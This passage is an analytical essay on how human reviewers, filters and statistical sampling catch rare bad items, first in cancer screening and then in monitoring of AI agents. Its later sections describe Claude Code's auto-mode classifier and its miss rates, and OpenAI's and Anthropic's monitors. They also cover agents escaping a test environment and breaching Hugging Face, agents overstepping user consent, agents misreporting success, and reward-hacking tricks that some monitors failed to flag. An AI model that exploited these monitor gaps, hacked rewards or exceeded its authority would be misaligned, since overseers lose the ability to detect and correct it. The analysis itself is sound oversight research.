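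Warnings about the software's mistakes have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) first found that a mild warning that incorrect use of the marks could make volunteers miss a cancer made no difference. In a second experiment, they told one group that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored, and told another group to use them. When half the images had a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on wrongly marked images. When 10% had a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

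The warned volunteers found as many of the correctly marked cancers as the others, so the warning did not remove the benefit of the marks. It did not eliminate over-reliance, because people were still influenced by marks they had been told to ignore. The comparison group had been told that the marks were accurate, so part of the difference between the groups may have come from that encouragement rather than from the warning.

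People can't ignore the marks, possibly because a red box automatically attracts attention. Patterson and Kunar therefore replaced the boxes with a message beside the image. They split 152 volunteers into four groups and showed each volunteer 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer. Two groups saw a message, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", only when the software suspected cancer. The other two saw a message beside every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software did not suspect cancer.

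Over-reliance persisted without the boxes, so it doesn't depend only on bright marks drawing the eye. When every image had a message, there was a larger gap in misses between images the software classified as suspicious and those it did not. People who read that cancer was absent or unlikely also needed more evidence before reporting it than people who saw no message. The group that saw "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images missed the fewest cancers overall, with no reliable difference in false alarms.

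The advantage of that design is uncertain because every group saw at least some messages. Contrary to the general pattern, volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more cancers with the message than without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Researchers also tested all the remedies on volunteers with little training, who spent seconds on each image. Experienced radiologists have more knowledge to weigh against a mark, though Taib's results suggest that they may need similar help.

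### When marks become a filter

Radiologists may still rely on marks when they read exams that software has already filtered. If the software forwards an exam because of a harmless cyst, the radiologist may examine the cyst and overlook an unmarked cancer elsewhere. Asking her to record an opinion before she sees the marks could help, but she would still know that the software had flagged the exam as suspicious.

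Knowing that an exam was flagged helps a reviewer less in a filtered queue than in an unfiltered list. In Kunar's experiment, images with a box had a 6.4% chance of cancer, compared with 0.5% for images without one. Every exam in a filtered queue has a flag, so she needs the score, the marked location or her own reading to decide which are worse than the others.

Discounting flags could be more harmful in a filtered queue than it was in Stockholm, where radiologists read every exam and could raise a concern without the AI. Every item in a filtered queue is there only because the software flagged it, like the Stockholm exams flagged by the AI alone, 4.6% of which the panel recalled. If reviewers dismiss too many of these flags, the pipeline will miss bad items that its first stage had caught.

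When software filters exams, reviewers never see the cancers in unflagged exams, rather than just paying them less attention. Taib's readers, by contrast, still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. A false mark can help under filtering, because an exam in which the software misses a cancer but marks harmless tissue may still reach the review queue.

Suppose again that software fails to mark 10% of cancers, and that radiologists without it would find 71% of these. If marks cause radiologists to find only 39% of them, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 percentage points. If a filter withholds all the exams with these cancers, it falls by 7.1 points. An organisation can reduce the filter's loss by lowering its threshold so that radiologists read more exams, but warnings and better-timed marks can't help, because they only affect how radiologists read the exams they open.

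## What the first stage never flags, and how to measure it

Even careful reviewers cannot catch a bad item that the first stage doesn't flag, and their organisation may never learn that it was missed. In a screening programme where people check only the flagged exams, the records show outcomes only for those exams.

### How a catch rate of 80% can look like 100%

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check, so the checked cases give a misleading estimate of the test's accuracy. Suppose 10,000 items arrive, 100 of them bad, and the first stage flags 80 of the bad items and 400 of the harmless ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that reviewers correctly judge every item they open.

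| | True figure | Reviewers check only flagged items | Reviewers also check a random 5% of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bad items known among the unflagged | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 100% | 98.8% |
| False alarm rate | 4% | 100% | 46% |
| Precision | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

If an organisation checks only flagged items and finds 80 bad ones, the first stage's catch rate will look like 100%, even if the true figure is 30%, because the organisation knows of no bad items that the first stage missed. The false alarm rate will also look like 100%, because every harmless item that anyone checked had been flagged. Of the three measures, only precision can be calculated correctly from the queue, because it is the share of flagged items that are bad.

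In the last column, reviewers open a twentieth of the unflagged items and find one of the 20 misses. Counting it as one miss hardly changes the catch rate. But each item they opened represents 20 unflagged items, so counting the miss as 20 gives the right total and lowers the estimated catch rate to 80%.

Complaints and accidents also reveal some misses, but nobody knows what share. If they revealed five of the 20 misses, the catch rate would appear to be 94%. A catch rate measured on Anthropic's 52 examples of agents overstepping their authority has the same weakness.

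### Workload and missed cancers in mammography

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by running triage software on old mammograms that people have already read. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) used about 2,650 exams from nine earlier reader studies. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) used 9,581 exams from ordinary screening in Malmö, Sweden. *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu, 2020) simulated triage on the exams of 7,364 women in Stockholm, and Ridley reports the results in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. A 2026 French study, which Murphy describes in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, covered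 55,589 exams.

| Study | Exams left unread | Cancers missed | How the researchers knew about the cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues | 17% | 1% | Tissue samples, at least a year of follow-up, or both |
| | 47% | 7% | |
| Lång and colleagues | 19% | 0 of 68 | Radiologists found them at screening, and tissue samples confirmed them |
| | 53% | 7 of 68 (10%) | |
| Dembrower and colleagues (2020 simulation) | 60% | 0% | Radiologists found them at screening |
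| | 70% | 0.3% | |
| | 80% | 2.6% | |
| French study | 77% (second reading only) | 1 of 12 (8%) | A second radiologist's reading led to the diagnosis |

As a programme leaves more exams unread, the rate of missed cancers among them rises quickly. At the rates from Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, a programme with 100,000 exams and 600 cancers would miss about six cancers if it left the first 17,000 exams unread, or one for every 2,800 exams. Leaving another 30,000 unread would miss about 36 more, or one for every 830.

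Their estimate of radiologists' accuracy after filtering is less reliable. They took the original readings and gave every excluded exam the lowest possible suspicion score. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful. They acknowledge this, and suggest that radiologists could recall more women from the filtered list to make up for the cancers the software excludes.

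On this assumption, the area under the curve changed by less than 1% at nearly all thresholds. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues say this supports the theory that radiologists also miss the cancers that AI misses. In one example with a very low score, none of six radiologists had recalled the woman. The Malmö study suggests otherwise. A panel of three radiologists reviewed the seven cancers in the lower-scoring half of the exams and judged six clearly visible. The panel knew the diagnoses, which makes a tumour easier to see, but radiologists had also found all seven during ordinary screening. A filter that removed the lower-scoring half would therefore have missed cancers that the programme was already catching.

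The Malmö and Stockholm percentages both leave out cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Dembrower and colleagues report that the software could set aside 60% of exams without missing a cancer, but they count only cancers that would otherwise have been found at that screening. They don't count interval cancers, which appear after a normal result but before the next screening. This is a fair way to compare triage with existing practice, but it makes the software's catch rate look higher than it is.

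In France, a second radiologist reads only the exams that the first has called normal or benign. *Evaluation of the Potential Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Solution*, the French study's registration on MedPath, limits the sample to these exams. The second radiologists probably made the 183 extra recalls that Murphy credits to the software, because researchers ran it on old exams. Twelve of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, and only one of the 12 cancers was in the 77% of exams that the software rated low-risk.

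RT Medical reports 0.47 interval cancers per 1,000 low-risk exams and 2.16 per 1,000 others, or roughly 20 and 28 cancers. Adding these to the 12 puts about 21 of 60 cancers, or 35%, in the low-risk group, instead of 8%. Dropping the second reading would not have lost those 20 interval cancers, because the second radiologist missed them too. But a low-risk rating was much weaker evidence that a woman was free of cancer than the count of one missed cancer suggests.

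Researchers can directly count what a filter misses if they run it alongside standard reading of every exam, as in Córdoba. Standard reading there found 11 cancers among the exams the software had classed as normal.

### The precedent of cervical smears

Laboratories automated the reading of cervical smears long before screening programmes tried it on mammograms. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes two designs, one in which a machine does the first screening alone and another in which it works with a technician. The FocalPoint Slide Profiler, made by Becton Dickinson, ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. It places the lowest-ranked slides in a category called "No Further Review", and a laboratory can archive these without anyone looking at them.

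*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial, tested this category along with automation more generally. It compared automation-assisted reading with manual reading of smears from women screened in Manchester between 2006 and 2009. One group's slides were read only manually. The other group was twice as large, and its slides were read both ways, with either FocalPoint or a rival system providing the automation. The researchers judged each method by how well it detected precancerous changes of at least moderate severity, confirmed in tissue.

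Reading the same slides both ways let the researchers see what manual readers found on slides the machine would have archived. But a woman whose slide looked normal in both readings would usually have had no reason to give a tissue sample, so disease that both methods missed would usually have stayed undetected. A paired trial can therefore show which method finds more disease while overstating the share of disease that either one finds.

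LabMedica reports that the National Health Service's cancer screening programmes approved "No Further Review", as recommended in the trial. The approval applied to slides that nobody would examine, so it is not evidence that automation-assisted reading of the remaining slides was as good as manual reading.

More recent proposals involve people more closely in the decision. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a model of the English programme in which AI would cut the time staff spend reviewing and reporting slides by almost 70%, and experts would still make the final diagnosis.

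*The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, found that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that AI had classed as normal. Because almost every slide is normal, this agreement is only weak evidence that the software would rarely archive an abnormal one. A cytologist who approved all of them without looking would have confirmed 100%. The study itself links missed abnormalities in manual reading to how rare abnormal slides are.

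### Random sampling and the rule of three

An organisation that can't have people review every item can still have them review a random sample of the unflagged ones. Random selection gives the sample the same expected share of bad items as the whole unflagged set. Ruling out a smaller share takes a larger sample.

If a share p of the unflagged items is bad, a randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − p. The probability that n items are all clean is

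(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the true share is no higher than p, the sample must be large enough that a share of p would produce an entirely clean result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that at most 1 in 10,000 unflagged items is bad, reviewers must check about 30,000 and find all of them clean.

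In the earlier example of 100,000 agent actions, reviewing the queue took 18 hours at a minute per action. Reviewing 30,000 unflagged actions at the same speed would take 500 hours. The sample would also probably fail the test, even though only five of the 98,906 unflagged actions are harmful, about half the permitted rate, because a random sample of 30,000 has an 84% chance of including at least one. If reviewers find exactly one harmful action, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and they need a sample of about 47,400 to support the same limit.

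The rule also works in reverse. If n sampled items are all clean, the share of bad items could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. In Malmö, screening found no cancer in the 1,829 exams with the two lowest scores, so the upper limit is 1.6 per 1,000. The rate among all the women was 7.1 per 1,000, so these exams carried less risk, but the sample is too small to show that the risk was close to zero. Similarly, a filter that loses 4% of cancers would still have a reasonable chance of losing none of the 68.

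Whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough depends on how many harmful actions the queue contains. Among 98,906 unflagged actions, that limit allows for about ten harmful ones. The first stage has then caught at least 90% of all harmful actions if the queue contains 95 of them, but possibly as few as half if it contains only ten. An organisation should choose the catch rate it needs first, then work out the limit and the sample size.

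### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on items that the first stage almost flagged. The seven low-scoring cancers in Malmö all had scores from 3 to 5, just below the cutoff. Checking only the exams in that range would have found all seven with about a third fewer readings than checking every exam scored 1 to 5.

To estimate the total number of misses from an uneven sample, reviewers have to weight each sampled item by the number of items it represents. Suppose there are 100,000 unflagged items. The 5,000 just below the threshold include 16 bad ones, and the other 95,000, which have lower scores, include four. Reviewers have time to check 2,000. A simple random sample of that size would contain 0.4 bad items on average, so reviewers would usually find none.

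If they instead check 1,500 items near the threshold and 500 with lower scores, they can expect to find about five bad ones. The 1,500 are 30% of the items near the threshold, so each bad item found there represents about 3.3. Finding five there would give an estimate of about 17 bad items in that group, close to the true 16.

This method is weakest at low scores. By the rule of three, finding no bad items in a sample of 500 is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or 570 bad items among the 95,000. If reviewers found one of the four, it would count as 190, and the estimate would be far too high. The low-scoring items also include the first stage's most confident mistakes, such as a new kind of harmful action that the classifier scores as routine. In the study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, nine cancers had scores of 1 or 2. Weighted sampling helps reviewers find ordinary near misses,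 but an organisation worried about confident mistakes still needs a large random sample of low-scoring items.

Items that a fixed rule has passed may have no score at all, so reviewers need to sample them as a separate group.

### Waiting for outcomes

A breast cancer that software misses may be discovered later, when it causes symptoms before the next screening. Screening programmes can count these interval cancers by matching their records to cancer registers, without rereading any mammograms. Researchers evaluated the large Swedish trial, in which a radiologist still saw every exam, this way. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard reading.

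Some interval cancers show no sign on the screening exam, so counting every one as a miss would overstate how many the first stage missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the outcome reviewed the screening exams of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed 17% of the cancers, and they found no sign of cancer in 41% of the exams. The rest showed slight signs, about half of them too vague to be significant.

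Delayed outcomes can also leave out real misses. A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening, when radiologists record it as a new detection. In the Stockholm simulation, 347 women had cancers found at the next screening. The software ranked the earlier mammograms of 121 of them among the riskiest 5% of those that radiologists had cleared. These high scores suggest that some of the cancers could have been found earlier, though they don't prove that a tumour was visible.

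The delay is also a problem. The French researchers used exams from 2015 to 2019 so that they would have two years of follow-up, and a programme that waits that long may have replaced its software by the time it gets a result. Delayed outcomes also reveal only harm that eventually becomes visible, as a cancer does. If an agent quietly copies a password, there may be no later sign that anyone connects to it.

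### The reviewer who checks the sample

Sampling unflagged items puts reviewers back to searching for rare bad items, which filtering was meant to spare them. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who opens 30,000 unflagged items will see about three bad ones. The ideal reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for both errors, caught 10% of bad items at a base rate of 1%. At 1 in 10,000, she would catch fewer than one in a thousand. Real reviewers probably don't shift their criterion that far, and an organisation can tell them that misses are serious, but it can't assume that a sample has no bad items because reviewers found none.

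The rule of three can allow for a reviewer's own misses:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × reviewer's catch rate)

If a reviewer catches half of the bad items she opens, she needs to check 60,000 items to support a limit of 1 bad item in 10,000. One way to estimate her catch rate is to plant items with known answers. The evidence suggests that planted items may also keep her alert, though mainly to bad items like those planted.

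Another option is to mix the sampled items into the ordinary queue without labels. In the agent example, adding 1,000 unflagged actions to a queue of 1,094 would lower its base rate from 8.7% to about 4.5%. That is still far above the rate the reviewer would see if she read the sample separately. She might still guess which actions the classifier had flagged, because those tend to look alarming. Adding all 30,000 at once would lower the base rate to 0.3% and lose most of the benefit of filtering. Adding 500 a week would take more than a year, and the proportion of bad items in the stream could change in that time.

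### When the base rate changes

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen to unreviewed cases after such a change. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. In conformal triage, software releases a patient without review if the set contains only "no event", flags the patient as urgent if it contains only "event", and asks for ordinary human review if it contains both or neither.

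The researchers used lung cancer diagnosis data to predict death within two years. They applied models trained on one group of patients to a second group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) had died. To adjust for the lower rate, they shifted every patient's predicted log odds of death by the same amount, so that the average prediction matched the death rate in a small pilot sample.

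For a model based on clinical information, the adjustment reduced the share of patients needing human review from 100% to 42.5%. But the software went from releasing none of the patients who died to releasing 39% of them. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so anyone tracking just that figure and the workload would have seen an improvement.

The guarantee permits this because it covers all patients together. If 10% of the sets may be wrong and 22.8% of patients die, all the errors can fall on those who die. The guaranteed coverage for them is therefore only

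1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.228 = 56%

When 10% or fewer of the items are bad, the guaranteed figure falls to zero, so software could release every bad item in a screening programme or a stream of agent actions and still meet a 90% guarantee.

Setting a separate threshold for patients who die closes this gap, but it requires enough known deaths in the sample used to set it. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine and, by the same formula, a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Li and colleagues' samples for this step averaged 7.1 deaths. With separate thresholds, the software released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to human review, so it saved almost no work.

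The exact percentages are uncertain. They are averages over 200 random divisions of the same 123 patients, and the share of patients who died that the software had released varied widely between divisions (standard deviation 21.5 percentage points). In a second model, based on features of the scans, the adjustment had almost no effect. With or without it, the software released about 41% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues could detect these failures because they knew what had happened to every patient, including those the software released.

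A change in the base rate can also make an earlier audit out of date, even if the classifier stays the same. If harmful actions in the agent example rose from 0.1% to 1% of the stream while the catch and false alarm rates stayed the same, the share of unflagged actions that were harmful would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Reviewers would notice, because harmful actions would go from 8.7% to 49% of their queue. But if the increase came from a new kind of harmful action that the classifier didn't recognise, the queue would look the same, and only a fresh sample of unflagged actions or a later incident would reveal the increase.

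## What reaches a human in current monitoring of AI agents

A radiologist reads a mammogram that screening software flags, but when a monitor flags an AI agent's action, the flag usually goes back to the agent or on to another program. People see only a small part of what the first stage flags, often as a summary or as a session in which several things have already gone wrong. This section starts with Claude Code's auto mode because Anthropic has published both its design and its error rates.

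### Auto mode, tier by tier

The first tier is a set of fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run without a check, and so does anything the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the commands most capable of doing damage would otherwise never reach the classifier.

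The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps a record the user can review. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the third tier, a classifier built on a language model.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a single yes or no. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

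The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. Including explanations and tool output also made the classifier worse at catching real cases of dangerous actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

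The user's words matter because many actions are harmful only in relation to the request. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

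### The error rates and the queue they would produce

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on the 52 real cases of agents overstepping their authority and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation.

| | False alarms (ordinary calls) | Misses (52 real cases) | Misses (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
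| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, along with about 11% of its correct flags on the real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the existing history.

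With only 52 cases, the 17% is imprecise. It corresponds to nine misses, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose that 0.1% of the actions reaching the classifier are harmful, and that a person reviews everything it flags. The odds formula then gives:

fast filter alone: 0.001 × (93.4% ÷ 8.5%) = 0.011, or a base rate of 1.1%

both stages: 0.001 × (83% ÷ 0.4%) = 0.21, or a base rate of 17%

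For 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the two queues would look like this:

| | Harmful actions in the queue | Harmless actions in the queue | Base rate | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% | 7 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% | 17 |

At a minute per action, a reviewer would need 143 hours for the first queue and eight for the second. The smaller queue saves time but results in about ten more misses per hundred harmful actions. To catch as many harmful actions overall, its reviewers would need a catch rate about 1.13 times as high as that of reviewers of the larger queue.

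Uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the second queue's base rate, which stays between 15% and 19% across the confidence interval. The assumption that 0.1% of actions are harmful matters much more. If only 0.01% were harmful, the queue's base rate would be 2%.

### Where a blocked action goes

This human queue is hypothetical, because auto mode returns most blocked actions to the agent, with the reason and an instruction not to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry once instead of taking up a person's time.

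After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the user sees the agent's ordinary requests as well as suspicious ones. In effect, the filter has selected the session for human attention but no longer selects the actions within it. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program instead ends the session without human review.

If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, they would rarely bring in the user. The chance that a given three harmless actions in a row would all trigger one would be about one in 16 million, and reaching 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But false alarms may not be independent, because an agent may try several versions of the same legitimate command and be wrongly blocked each time. Sessions that reach the user probably contain harmful actions more often than single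 blocks do, but error rates for individual actions aren't enough to estimate how much more often.

The number of blocks also does not show how useful they are. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false alarm rate, a session in which 26 harmless actions reach the classifier has a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure if about that many harmless actions reach the classifier in a typical session.

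### What later versions changed

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier is told whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier gets a list of what has changed. Anthropic also added rules on where secrets and confidential information may go.

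Another change added a "hard deny" for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. The classifier is supposed never to approve these, even if the user asks. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against one set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

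The 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas the 52 real cases involved agents that were trying to help and users whose consent was unclear. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Only repeating the test on the original 52 cases, or on similar new ones, would show whether the classifier has improved at judging consent.

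Anthropic also had a model regrade sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags as well as on how often agents do harm. If the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, the auto mode figure would be lower even with equal rates of harm. In both modes, well over 90% of the flagged sessions contained no serious unrequested harm.

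### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's internal monitoring reviews what agents have already done. According to IT Brief UK, the company said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. None triggered the highest-level alert, which is reserved for rare and serious cases such as an AI coherently scheming.

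If there were 20 million runs, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. But many of the alerts came from staff testing the system, so the queue contained more genuine cases than the agents' ordinary behaviour would have produced.

OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. This 100% catch rate covers only known cases, so it leaves out anything that both the employees and the monitor missed. Similarly, the absence of top-level alerts rules out only behaviour that the monitor would have recognised.

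In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI research model escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the incident began in cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded system, which has four automated layers before the human response.

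OpenAI's first layer uses lightweight classifiers called activation probes, which are set to catch as much as possible, even if that means extra false alarms. OpenAI also passes a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The sample adds little to the catch rate. If the probes missed 10% of bad activity, checking 5% of what they let through would raise the share forwarded from 90% to only 90.5%. The sample is mainly useful for measuring what the probes miss. But a language model checks it, so OpenAI can count only the misses that the model detects. A person would have to read some of the same sample to find the others.

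Internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the language model that reads the agent's recent work. For sensitive work, an extra layer after the investigating agent compares the monitored agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. The person therefore starts with a case that software has assembled.

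High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This shows that the system can detect a known incident of that kind. The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to find it during live work, but neither case gives a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

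Outside OpenAI, flagged cases don't routinely go to the company's staff, and the reviewer is usually the customer. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, advises showing the error to the person responsible for the task, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It warns that an action may have finished before the monitor identifies a problem. A customer may see very few alerts, and has less chance than OpenAI's staff to learn how often the alerts are right.

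Better-behaved agents also change the review queue. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags include false alarms, so if those had stayed constant while misbehaviour halved, the number of flags would have fallen by less than half. Either most of Sol's flags were correct, or Astra also caused fewer false alarms.

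If false alarms don't fall along with bad behaviour, a smaller share of the actions in the review queue will be harmful when the agent is safer. In the auto mode example, halving the overall rate of harmful actions to 0.05% would lower their share of the queue from 17% to 9%.

### Anthropic's log review

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents filters out even more before human review. In February 2026, a researcher read about one full transcript for every 500 flags the first monitor raised.

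Most decisions about what deserves attention are therefore automated, including those made by the second classifier and the tool that writes the summaries. Each step that removes false alarms can also remove real cases. If each of four steps in a row kept 90% of the bad sessions it received, only 66% would reach a person. A company that measures only its first monitor's catch rate could greatly overestimate how many bad sessions its staff read about.

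### How well models detect reward hacking

Much recent research on the accuracy of such monitors concerns reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. A monitor has to distinguish this from honest failure, which can also leave an agent with a higher score than its work deserves.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test around this distinction. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its score was the share of orders it marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it, reversed the suspicious step and checked whether the score fell. The score did not fall if the agent had recorded the wrong quantities by honest mistake.

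The 60 runs included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. The other two contained a different kind of cheating, and Kezendirane left them out. With one prompt, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Rewriting the prompt mostly shifted the monitor's criterion for flagging a run, much as a change in base rate shifts a person's criterion.

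A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine of the 14 cheating attempts and flagged only one honest failure. Two fixed rules did better than either model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm. But the rules described exactly the two cheating methods being tested, so they could not have caught a new method.

Kezendirane also tried a new method, in which the agent added easy, unrequested orders to raise its completion rate. Gemini flagged none of the 30 runs that used it, even with a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. In its explanations, Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but did not treat them as cheating. A person reading that description might have recognised the problem, but in a filtered system nobody would have seen it.

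The small monitor had the opposite problem. It flagged all 25 runs with the new method when it received their full records, and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log could easily dismiss a correct flag.

Monitors may also lack the evidence they need. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two agents got full marks, one by working out the answers from the data and the other by downloading them from a public website. The paper's system, which records events on the computer running the test, identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts.

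Of the 456 runs that people had labelled for this research, 69% contained a hack. If accuracy means the share of runs correctly classified as having a hack or not, flagging every run would have been 69% accurate, far better than the transcript detector. People who read only transcripts would also lack the evidence the detector lacked, which is a good reason for OpenAI to compare an agent's record with network logs before it alerts anyone.

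### Precision outside the test set

Hacks are probably far more common in these test sets than in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. The table uses the odds formula to calculate what each detector's precision would be if 2% of runs contained a hack. The last row uses a test from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), in which researchers inserted the correct answer into runs their detector had cleared. The detector then flagged 36 of the 38 runs where nothing the agent did accounted for the answer, and two of the 45 where the agent's code had produced it.

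| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 2% of runs contain a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more lenient criterion | 93% | 55% | 35% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 2% | 90% | 37% |
| Two fixed rules | 100% | 2% | 93% | 47% |
| *Trust Layer* detector | 95% | 4% | 95% | 30% |

The small monitor would barely enrich the queue. The other figures are rough because each rests on only one or two false alarms. Gemini's single false alarm in 44 honest runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 12%, which would put its precision at a 2% base rate anywhere from 77% down to 10%.

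*Trust Layer* also reports a hand check of 63 of its detector's ordinary flags, all of which were correct. The flags came from two agents that had reached answers without doing the work, one in about one run in eight and the other in about one run in two. These high base rates make a perfect record easier to achieve than it would be in ordinary coding sessions.

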